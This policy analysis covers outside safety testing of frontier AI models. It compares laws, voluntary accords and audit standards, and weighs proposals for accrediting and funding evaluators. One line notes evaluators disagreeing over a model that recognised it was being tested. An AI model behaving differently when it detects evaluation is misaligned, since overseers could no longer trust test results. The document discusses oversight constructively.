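California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

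An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that exaggerated an outside test in its report could be fined.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to give anyone access to a model before release.

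### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains.

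Each company promised four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
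- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and oversees repairs

Under the accord, the external evaluator examines the company's controls. Such a review could catch lapses like Anthropic's leaving filters off for its contractors. But the accord doesn't require the evaluator to test a model before release, so a company could comply with a review done months after launch. The published terms set no deadline or minimum level of access, and they don't require anyone to publish the results.

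Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The Paris Call

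A week before the accord, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November, is much less demanding.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives testers three days could therefore keep doing so without breaking this commitment.

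The signatories also made a more useful commitment, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. If they carry it out, readers could compare tests of different companies' models, a comparison METR deliberately avoided encouraging in its own report on four developers. But the signatories set no date, and they would decide which findings are sensitive.

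The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with the declaration still open to new signatures. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States and China are on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considered it too weak.

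| Company | EU Code (2025) | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |

Meta has therefore signed only the accord, which doesn't call for outside testing before release.

### Standards from the evaluators' side

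Evaluators and researchers have been writing their own standards. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

What counts as sufficient access therefore depends on the question. Testing the safeguards, for example, requires different access from testing what the model can do without them. The rule is sensible, but like the EU's Code, it doesn't specify which kind of access each test requires. It may be most useful in negotiations, where an evaluator could cite it to justify turning down a test too limited to answer the question.

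*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what a tester can do with a model.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole organisation.
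- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted. This level isn't yet feasible.
- At AAL-4, which isn't feasible either, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers who are within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's autumn work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since METR interviewed staff and studied internal data. Most tests that last a week and cover a single checkpoint would be AAL-1 at best.

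The paper proposes that companies be allowed to publish redacted reports, but that boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text. If this had applied to METR's November assessment, a regulator might have read the passages that Anthropic refused to show a parliamentary committee.

### No rule for customers and promoters

With one partial exception, none of these laws, pledges or standards governs which customers or promoters may use a model early. The exception is the voluntary US testing framework, under which officials may help choose early partners for models with strong hacking abilities. The EU's Code mentions limiting access to vetted users, but only as one example of how a company might reduce a risk. US consumer law requires promoters to disclose their ties to a company but doesn't cover who gets a model first.

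A developer could therefore comply with all of them and still give a YouTuber two weeks with a model and an outside safety team only three days. It could also put the model into a customer's product before the outside tests finished, as long as the model wasn't yet on the EU market.

### How auditors and bank examiners differ

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* draws on financial audit. The table compares bank supervision and financial audit with AI evaluation, using American practice for national banks and publicly listed companies.

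| | Financial audit | Bank supervision | Outside AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiner? | A committee of the company's board | The government supervisor | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | The company | The bank, through fees to the supervisor | The developer, donors or a government |
| Who can demand documents? | The auditor, who can otherwise refuse a clean opinion | The supervisor, by law | Evaluators can only ask, but the European Commission can demand them |

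Banks pay for their own supervision, so an examiner can be independent even when its money comes from the company it examines. It matters more that a bank can't choose its supervisor or replace one that is too strict. If a fund paid AI evaluators but developers still picked them, developers could still avoid strict ones.

Financial auditors are more like Accenture, because the company hires and pays them. But a listed company needs an auditor's opinion, so refusing to hand over documents can seriously harm it. When Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suffered no comparable harm and released the model as planned.

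*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests ways to give evaluators similar leverage without a general law. Governments could require an audit before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health care and defence. They could also specify what insurance must cover, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. A developer that wanted those government contracts would then need an evaluator's report, so the evaluator would have the stronger bargaining position.

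### Fairer ways to choose testers

The simplest reform is for developers to publish their criteria for choosing pre-release testers, as the EU's Code already requires for free access after release. A rejected group could then see what it lacked. But a developer can write criteria to fit the testers it already likes. Vague criteria, such as "rigorous methods", would justify any choice, while precise ones could favour established groups. The qualifications the Code lists as useful for evaluation teams include a doctorate, a published test method or three years' relevant work, which many academics could meet. Its information security requirement would be harder for a small university team. Published criteria would do more good if the developer also had to report how many groups applied and why it rejected any of them.

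Accreditation would take part of the judgement away from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a tiered programme with specialist certificates, so that one group might qualify for biology and another for hacking. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The non-profit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

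Accreditation only works if people agree on what good work looks like, and the field has little such agreement. Two competent teams disagreed about whether they could report anything useful on a model that recognised tests. Accrediting evaluators now might reward paperwork or lock in today's methods just as models outgrow them. It could also protect established evaluators from newcomers, and the paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might be accredited first. A modest start would be to accredit evaluators on what people already know how to check, such as security and conflicts of interest, and leave the choice of methods open for now.

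Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture directly. Pooled funding would help groups that can't afford to refuse a developer's money. But money alone wouldn't get them access to an unreleased model, so the fund would need the right to assign evaluators as well as pay them. Whoever ran the fund would then hold much of the power that developers hold now, and the largest contributors would probably want seats on its board.

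Reserving a share of early access for academics would address a complaint that dates back to GPT-2. A developer with 20 places for outside testers might keep five for university researchers and fill them by lottery from the qualified applicants. Academics are more likely to study risks that neither the developer nor the government has thought of, and they advance their careers by publishing. But most universities can't protect a dangerous model as well as a specialist laboratory can, and someone with an untested idea might take the place of a team with a proven test for biological weapons.

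That is a good reason to exclude helpful-only versions and model internals from such a scheme, at least at first. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the ordinary version with its safeguards on, which some reviewers already get before launch.
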